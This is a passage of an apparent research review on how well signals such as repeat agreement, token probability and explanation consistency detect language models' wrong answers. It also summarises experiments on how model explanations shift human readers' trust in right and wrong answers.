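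If a better model made only 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the check would flag 15 of them and about 48 right answers, so most of its flags would be false. The share of correct verdicts can also make a check look more useful than it is. Treating flagged answers as wrong and the rest as right gives 820 correct verdicts on the original 1,000 answers, but trusting every answer gives 800. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it leaves unflagged, here (0.30 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.63.

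### Repeat agreement on a dental exam

In *Predicting LLM Correctness in Prosthodontics Using Metadata and Hallucination Signals*, Susanto, Pranawiyana and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B on 98 of the 150 questions in the 2025 US exam for residents in prosthodontics, the branch of dentistry that replaces missing teeth. They left out questions with images and those that cited books. Each model answered each question five times under each of three prompts, which asked for only a letter, an answer followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by an answer. The most common letter counted as the model's answer.

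A simple predictor then estimated whether that answer was right from two signals, the repeat agreement and the log probability of the chosen letter. Susanto and colleagues trained it on 97 questions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every question. The label was a wrong option, whatever the explanation contained. The counts below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

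| Model and prompt | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, letter only | 25 | 6 | 2 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o, answer-then-explain | 23 | 1 | 3 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4o, explain-then-answer | 25 | 8 | 3 | 0.822 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, letter only | 26 | 11 | 7 | 0.643 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answer-then-explain | 26 | 10 | 5 | 0.591 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, explain-then-answer | 27 | 14 | 7 | 0.736 |

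When GPT-4o explained before answering, the check caught 32% of the errors and flagged 4% of the right answers. When it answered first, the check caught one error in 23 and its AUROC was no better than chance. The prompt order made no significant difference to how often the five attempts agreed, so there is no clear sign that explaining first helped by making the attempts diverge when the model was unsure.

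With so few errors, the AUROC values are very uncertain. Susanto and colleagues also used the two signals to predict whether each explanation contained a hallucination, and gave those predictions to the main predictor as extra inputs. For GPT-4o under answer-then-explain, the AUROC rose from 0.484 to as much as 0.763. The extra inputs were calculated from the same two signals, and they attribute the improvement to random noise. If noise can change the AUROC that much, it may also explain part of the gap between 0.484 and 0.822.

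### Labels from a reference explanation

Susanto and colleagues also gave the predictor actual hallucination labels. For each question, GPT-4o extracted a paragraph explaining the right answer, and two prosthodontists reviewed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the models' explanations for statements that contradicted this paragraph and for new claims that changed the core of the argument. It also checked for failures of answer-explanation consistency, in which the explanation "does not support its final answer". Susanto and colleagues call this logical hallucination.

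When the predictor was given the number of explanations (out of five) with each fault, its AUROC rose to 0.897 for GPT-4o under answer-then-explain, and ranged from 0.889 to 0.929 across both models and both orders. Susanto and colleagues present this as an upper bound, because a user wouldn't normally have the reference paragraph. The fault labels also nearly reveal whether the answer is right, because a model that picks the wrong option will usually write something that contradicts an explanation of the right one.

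Consistency failures contributed little to this result because they were rare. The judge found them in about 2% of questions in three of the four combinations of model and order, and in about 10% for GPT-4o under explain-then-answer. For GPT-4o under answer-then-explain, 2% is about 2 questions, so even a perfect consistency check would have caught at most about 2 of the 23 errors. Contradictions of the reference were far more common, at 30% of questions for the same model and order.

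One question compared two surface treatments for zirconia, a ceramic used in dental crowns. A model wrote that oxygen plasma makes the surface easier to wet and therefore produces a stronger bond. According to the reference, the bond was weaker. The explanation supported the model's wrong answer, so a consistency check would have passed it.

Repeat agreement and letter probability were almost useless for predicting which explanations had these faults. For GPT-4o under answer-then-explain, a classifier using them did no better than always predicting no fault. GPT-OSS-120B under explain-then-answer was a partial exception, with 67% accuracy on contradictions compared with 54% for always predicting the more common label. The labels concern false or unsupported statements, but they come from a judge that nobody had tested on dentistry. The judge also relied on a single paragraph per question,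 so a true statement can be labeled a fault if the paragraph omits it.

### Coherent explanations of wrong answers

Explanations that don't support the answer were also too rare to account for most errors on an economics exam. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but leaves the solution unchanged. Each answer was a number, a set of numbers, a category or a formula, rather than a multiple-choice option. Another model, Grok 4.3, compared the answers and reasoning with a verified solution. It also judged whether each answer followed from the reasoning shown, which Akimitsu calls coherence.

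When the prompt asked for an explanation, the results were:

| Measure | Without the red herring | With the red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is right | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the verified solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Stability of the answer over five runs (1 = no change) | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The red herring raised the share of wrong answers by 13 percentage points but the share of incoherent responses by only 1.3 points. With the red herring, 50.9% of the answers were wrong and 15.4% of the responses were incoherent. Even if every incoherent response had a wrong answer, a check for incoherence would catch only about 30% of the errors.

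The models' difficulty ratings were not useful as a warning either. On average, the models rated problems with a red herring 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, although that difference could be due to chance.

Akimitsu also reports that the red herring made answers more repeatable in models with no reasoning mode and less repeatable in models that reason by default. This would make repeat agreement more useful for reasoning models, but the average change was less than 0.02 in either direction. Every run also used a temperature of zero, at which a model picks the most probable token each time, so the results are weak evidence of how much a model's answers vary when it samples normally.

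### Right answers with faulty explanations

Studies that label only wrong answers can't measure how often a right answer comes with a bad explanation. Zhang and Nguyen, in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, studied this in 21 Claude, Mistral and Llama models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the models 448 questions from GPQA and 500 exam-style questions about Amazon's cloud services, and told them in the prompts that their reasoning would affect their grades. For each right answer, a Claude model compared the explanation with the official one and passed or failed it.

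| Model | GPQA: right answer | GPQA: right answer and explanation | Cloud: right answer | Cloud: right answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 51.1% | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 22.5% | 70.4% | 25.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 4.0% | 42.8% | 12.2% |

Across the 21 models, requiring a correct explanation lowered scores by 10 to 26 percentage points on GPQA and by 9 to 45 on the cloud questions.

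The task in one chemistry question was to count the oxygen atoms in the main product of a reaction. The product is cyclohexanone, which has one. A model wrongly identified it as methyl cyclopentanone, which also has one, and so chose the right option. Other right answers may have been guesses. Mistral 7B scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA, so unsurprisingly few of its right answers had acceptable explanations.

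An explanation could fail without containing a false statement. On conceptual questions, the judge could also fail an explanation for not covering why important wrong options were wrong, even though the prompt for single-answer questions limited the reasoning to four or five sentences. The judges were themselves Claude models, and the recent Claude Sonnet models had the smallest drops on both sets. An independent judge might have found a smaller gap between models.

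Zhang and Nguyen graded explanations only when the answer was right, so their results can't show how well faulty explanations identify wrong answers. But on the cloud questions, almost two thirds of Llama 3.3 70B's right answers had explanations that failed. If a check flagged any of these answers, a study that judged the check against the answer key would count the flag as a false alarm.

### Reasoning and the warning signs

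Explaining first made the signals more useful on the dental exam, but other experiments have found the opposite. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions directly and after a chain of thought. They used the probabilities of the option letters to detect wrong options. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B and for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason:

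| Model and question set | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, after reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek, ARC Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 72.4% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
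| DeepSeek, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their errors harder to detect, probably because even a bad argument for an answer raises the probability the model assigns to it.

A user may still be better off with the reasoning. On the 1,172 ARC Challenge questions, Llama made about 111 errors when it answered directly and about 27 after reasoning. A check on the direct answers would have to catch more than 84 of the 111 errors to leave fewer than reasoning did without a check. Reasoning may also have corrected the errors that were easiest to detect and left the harder ones, which would lower the AUROC. On the dental exam, whether the explanation came before or after the answer didn't significantly affect accuracy, so this effect was probably weaker there.

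Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on open questions and news summaries. They labelled a reply as a hallucination if it didn't match the reference, so again they didn't check every statement in it. Chain-of-thought prompts lowered the AUROC in 440 of 768 (57%) combinations of prompt, model, dataset, labelling method and detector. If the prompts had no effect, it would fall in about half of them by chance, so this is modest evidence of a general decline.

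Step-by-step prompting weakened detectors that ask a model to assess its own reply the most, and affected those that compare several samples less. In one example, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. When prompted to reason step by step, it cited IMDb and Wikipedia as reliable sources, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The researchers drew more samples for two of the detectors, and the right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one and 1 of 20 for the other, so comparing samples still provided some warning.

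### When wrong answers coincide

Comparing samples can reveal wrong answers only if those answers vary from sample to sample. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this variation in 74,944 samples from open models in the Qwen, Olmo and Gemma families. Two of the Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so the two modes can be compared within the same model. The label was whether the final answer was wrong.

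For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of the wrong answers match:

*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *nₐ* is the number of times the model gave a particular wrong answer *a*. Suppose a model answers the planet question eight times and is wrong six times, choosing Venus four times and Earth and Mars once each. Then *C* is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six wrong answers were Venus, it would be 1.

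Turning reasoning on raised the average *C* in all ten combinations of model and question set. On the two multiple-choice sets, it rose from 0.59–0.65 to 0.74–0.77. A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the two averages cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in each mode. One combination had too few such problems, and *C* rose in the other nine.

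Repeat agreement was still a good signal. On the four question sets other than MATH-500, a collection of mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without it for the smaller Qwen model, and 0.830 and 0.893 for the larger one. The number of problems the model got mostly wrong also fell with reasoning, by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Althoubi's title therefore overstates the failure of repeat agreement, which misses many repeated errors but still ranks most wrong answers below most right ones.

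Letter probability may be less dependable. In a predictor that combined six signals, a high probability for the answer counted in favour of the smaller Qwen model's answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi concludes that confidence in the answer predicts error once the model reasons. But a signal can have a negative weight in a combined predictor because it overlaps with the others, so the result doesn't show that high confidence predicts error by itself.

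Lucky guesses also limit the AUROC on multiple-choice questions, and Althoubi gives a general formula for the limit. If a model's accuracy is *a* and a random guess is right with probability *c*, the share of questions it knows is *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and the highest possible AUROC is

[*K* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*] / *a*.

For the earlier example of a model that knows 60 of 100 answers, this again gives 0.93. The limit is much lower for weak models. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the GPQA questions right, and over half of those right answers were probably lucky. Its limit was only about 0.735, so the AUROC of 0.605 for its repeat agreement is less poor than it looks.

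### Stable beliefs and stable explanations

These results have a common cause, which is that the checks tend to miss errors a model makes consistently. A model that has learned that Venus spins fastest will choose D in nearly every sample and give the same false reason each time, so repeat agreement, stable explanations and RACE would all tend to rate D as reliable. A check of whether the explanation supports the option would also accept this answer, along with the confabulations that Cox and colleagues produced by steering. Wrong answers are easier to catch when the model doesn't know which planet spins fastest, because its chosen letters and reasons are more likely to vary.

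Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, separated these two kinds of error by giving 16 older open models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the options in a different order. On a question about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, while its instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across the different forms, but on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, a much larger share of answers changed with the form.

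Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detectors on three question sets. For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over right answers and over wrong ones, then used the 16 pairs of averages to test whether scores differed between right and wrong answers. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 tests, but the difference between right and wrong answers in only 6.

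Ganesh and colleagues conclude from this that the detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. That conclusion is too strong, because half of the tests did find a difference between right and wrong answers, and a significance test on averages doesn't measure how well a detector separates individual answers. But on TruthfulQA, where most errors were persistent, none of the four detectors distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which fits the explanation.

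Althoubi reports that Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and separated errors that were the same in every sample from those that varied. They tested how well semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning, detected each kind. Farquhar and colleagues had used this measure to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the identical ones. The low figure is almost true by definition, because identical answers have the lowest possible entropy.

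The two figures help explain why results differ so much between studies. If a detector compares both kinds of error with the same right answers, its overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of error is. That average would be about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were identical in every sample, but about 0.55 if four fifths were. The same detector can therefore look good on questions that make a model guess and nearly useless on questions about common misconceptions.

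### Checking answers against facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote questions on which many of models' wrong answers are confident. Each of the 2,925 questions in their Scientist QA set describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In a simplified example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description says the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

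Hu and colleagues compared several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, labelling each answer by whether the model chose the wrong scientist. SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Manakul and colleagues in 2023, measures how well further samples from the model agree with its reply. SAPLMA is a classifier that reads the model's activations. MiniCheck is a fact-checker, and Hu and colleagues gave it the scientists' full profiles after the model had answered.

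| Detector | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, questions whose facts the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SAPLMA | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided check | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, comparing the two candidates | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The methods that compare samples scored close to chance. Hu and colleagues attribute this to confident errors, but guessing may also have contributed, because a guess between two names is right half the time. By Althoubi's formula, if a model got 60% of such questions right and guessed whenever it didn't know, no signal in its own output could have an AUROC above 0.67. The test also covers one small model, and the researchers chose pairs of scientists for their similarity, so the scores would probably be higher on ordinary questions.

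MiniCheck's advantage came from the profiles, which contain the deciding fact. A user who had them could include them in the prompt. When Hu and colleagues did this with newer models from four companies, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst made errors on 3.4% of questions.

Some confident errors occur because the model fails to apply facts it can produce, rather than because it has a false belief. Hu and colleagues also asked the newer models about the deciding facts in separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist in 699 of the 2,925 cases, but in 61% of those it answered both separate questions correctly. GPT-5.2 made fewer errors, and in more than half of them it also answered both questions correctly.

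Such errors might be detectable without outside information. Hu and colleagues suggest asking a model about the relevant facts separately and comparing its responses with its original answer, but they have not tested this as a way to detect errors. For Claude, the method could detect up to 424 of the 699 errors. In the other 275, Claude got at least one of the separate questions wrong, and that false belief could be consistent with its wrong choice.

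## What explanations do to human readers' judgement

Most people who use a language model have no hallucination detector, so they read the answer and its explanation and decide whether to believe it. An experimenter can test whether explanations help by measuring how often readers accept right and wrong answers with and without them. Suppose readers who see only the chosen option accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If adding explanations changes these figures to 75% and 65%, readers have become more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the figures become 75% and 40%, the explanations have improved their judgement.

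### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants could click the links but could not search the internet, and nobody told them whether Theta was right.

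GPT-4o wrote the explanations, each justifying an answer that the researchers had chosen. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them real and mostly accurate. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

| Theta's reply contained | Readers agreed when Theta was right | Readers agreed when Theta was wrong | Readers' average accuracy |
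|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The questions were chosen to be difficult, so readers accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when Theta gave no explanation. The differences between rows therefore matter more than the absolute levels. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between these two increases. On a seven-point scale, readers rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

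Explanations also made readers more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions that might have exposed a mistake. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of readers wrote a follow-up question after seeing a bare answer, but only 28% did after reading an explanation.

With sources, participants agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, readers who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of this gap may be because careful readers are more likely to click. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

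### When readers can see a contradiction

Three of GPT-4o's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer, and none of its explanations for right answers did. In one, the model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, it answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

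Readers agreed with 83.3% of Theta's wrong answers when its explanation was consistent with the answer, and with 69.7% when the explanation contradicted it. Without any explanation, they agreed with about 73%. A consistent explanation therefore raised agreement by about ten points, while a contradictory one lowered it by only about three.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers did not insert the contradictions deliberately. They occurred in only three questions, and people may have been more likely to disagree with Theta on those three anyway. Comparing agreement on the same questions with and without the contradictory sentence would show how much difference the contradiction made. At most 155 participants saw a contradictory explanation, and 19 wrote afterwards that they had rejected answers because Theta contradicted itself. Others may have noticed without mentioning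 it.

In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and those who noticed an inconsistency often asked further questions. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car appeared before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, and the participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. But when ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases.

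The contradictions in the main experiment resemble non-entailment, because the facts in the explanation support a different answer from the one the model chose. A reader who divides 213 by 430 can correct Theta without any outside knowledge. A confabulation, such as the claim that Venus spins fastest, doesn't help readers correct the answer, and it gives those who know nothing about Venus more reason to trust a wrong one.

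### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An earlier experiment found that wrong explanations did more harm. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as misleading as possible. Groups of 16 received different kinds of help, including explanations from GPT-3.5, which had read the relevant Wikipedia passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

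| Help shown to readers | Readers' accuracy where GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Readers' accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, readers did about equally well with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), and they spent one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they would have done better with no help.

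Arguments on both sides reduced this harm but also made right explanations less useful. If *e* is the share of explanations that are wrong, the table implies an accuracy of 87 − 52*e* with one explanation and 73 − 17*e* with both arguments. The two are equal at *e* = 0.4, so two-sided arguments would give higher accuracy only if more than 40% of explanations were wrong. This assumes readers would behave the same way whatever the error rate. It also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, although in medicine, for example, accepting a wrong answer may be much worse than rejecting a right one.

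In Si and colleagues' study, readers who correctly overruled a wrong explanation cited a contradiction within it 40.7% of the time. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers overruled wrong explanations only 35% of the time, so they overruled about one in seven of all wrong explanations because of a contradiction.

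Readers made a similar check when they saw both arguments. Despite its instructions, GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote two arguments for the same verdict, and readers adopted that verdict in about 27% of their responses. But flaws in reasoning can also mislead readers, who blamed poor reasoning in the explanation in 25% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct verdict.

### Experiments with newer models

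Explanations from a newer model improved students' judgement on multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%, more than the 60% they would have got by always accepting its answer.

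The explanations raised students' agreement with ChatGPT-5's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, they raised the share of students who found the right option from 27.5% to 47.5%. Each group had only 20 students. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so at least one of them is probably a mistake, but the gain in accuracy is still large.

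This result may differ from Kim and colleagues' because an LSAT question contains the facts needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of an explanation against the passage, but can't check Brazil's population that way. This doesn't explain why explanations by human experts helped much less, with a score of 55.5%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but acknowledge that their studies can't isolate the cause.

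Their other studies used visual puzzles. In one, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. The students' confidence barely changed after they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested readers who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. They showed high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

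| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments made readers accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but their figures show that the summaries did too. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without raising acceptance of wrong ones. Only the argument for the answer raised acceptance of both. Each group had 25 people and each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

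Participants also said that the arguments in favour helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with only 56.5% for R1's full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after seeing R1's answer, so readers' sense of understanding is a poor guide to faithfulness. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, many participants also thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers.

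### Doctors and lay readers

Lay readers may find it easier to recognise a coherent medical explanation than an accurate one. Besides testing models on exam questions, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay readers to rate, from 1 to 5, replies by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 medical forum posts. The replies were short free text, not explanations of a chosen option.

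The physicians rated ChatGPT's replies as more accurate than Gemini's (4.03 and 3.49) and much more complete (4.19 and 2.98). Lay readers trusted the two almost equally (3.98 and 3.83). They found Gemini's replies easier to understand but ChatGPT's advice easier to act on.

Among ChatGPT's replies, laypeople's trust correlated at 0.50 with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency but at only 0.03 with their ratings of medical accuracy. For Gemini, trust correlated with both (0.45 and 0.47), and for Claude it correlated with neither. These results are tentative because each correlation comes from 30 replies, the raters agreed only moderately, and the study calculated 45 such correlations, of which about two would reach significance by chance.

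Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but physicians cannot observe how a model produced its advice.

### Showing readers a consistency warning

None of these experiments tested warning readers that an explanation doesn't support its answer. Kim and colleagues suggest automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions but have not tried it, so any claim about the effect of such a warning is an inference from the other results.

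A warning would probably help some readers notice contradictions they now miss. It would be most useful if it showed the conflicting statements, such as "more than two thirds" beside "213 million" and "430 million", because readers could then check the conflict themselves. A warning that showed only a number might help less. In the LSAT study, students who saw ChatGPT-5's probability for each option scored 47.0%, no better than those who saw only its answer. The model had often given very high probabilities to wrong options.

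A warning could also make readers abandon right answers, which is a greater risk with four options than with two. Suppose a share *q* of flagged answers are wrong, and readers replace every flagged answer with a random choice from the other three options. They correct *q*/3 of the flagged answers and change 1 − *q* from right to wrong, so they gain only if *q* is above 75%. If 60 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, they correct 20 and get 40 wrong that were right. Readers would do better if the explanation pointed to the right option or if they looked up the answer.

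Readers might also take the absence of a warning as approval. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants treated missing links as a sign that something was wrong, so people evidently draw conclusions from what a reply lacks. A consistency check would leave most wrong answers in the economics and dental studies unflagged. If readers trusted unflagged answers more, the check could make them more likely to accept the errors it missed.

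The closest existing evidence on whether a consistency warning would help readers is discouraging. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of making people rely less on a model's advice and found that these reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. A proper test of a consistency warning would include false alarms on right answers and compare how often readers accept unflagged wrong answers with and without the warning system.
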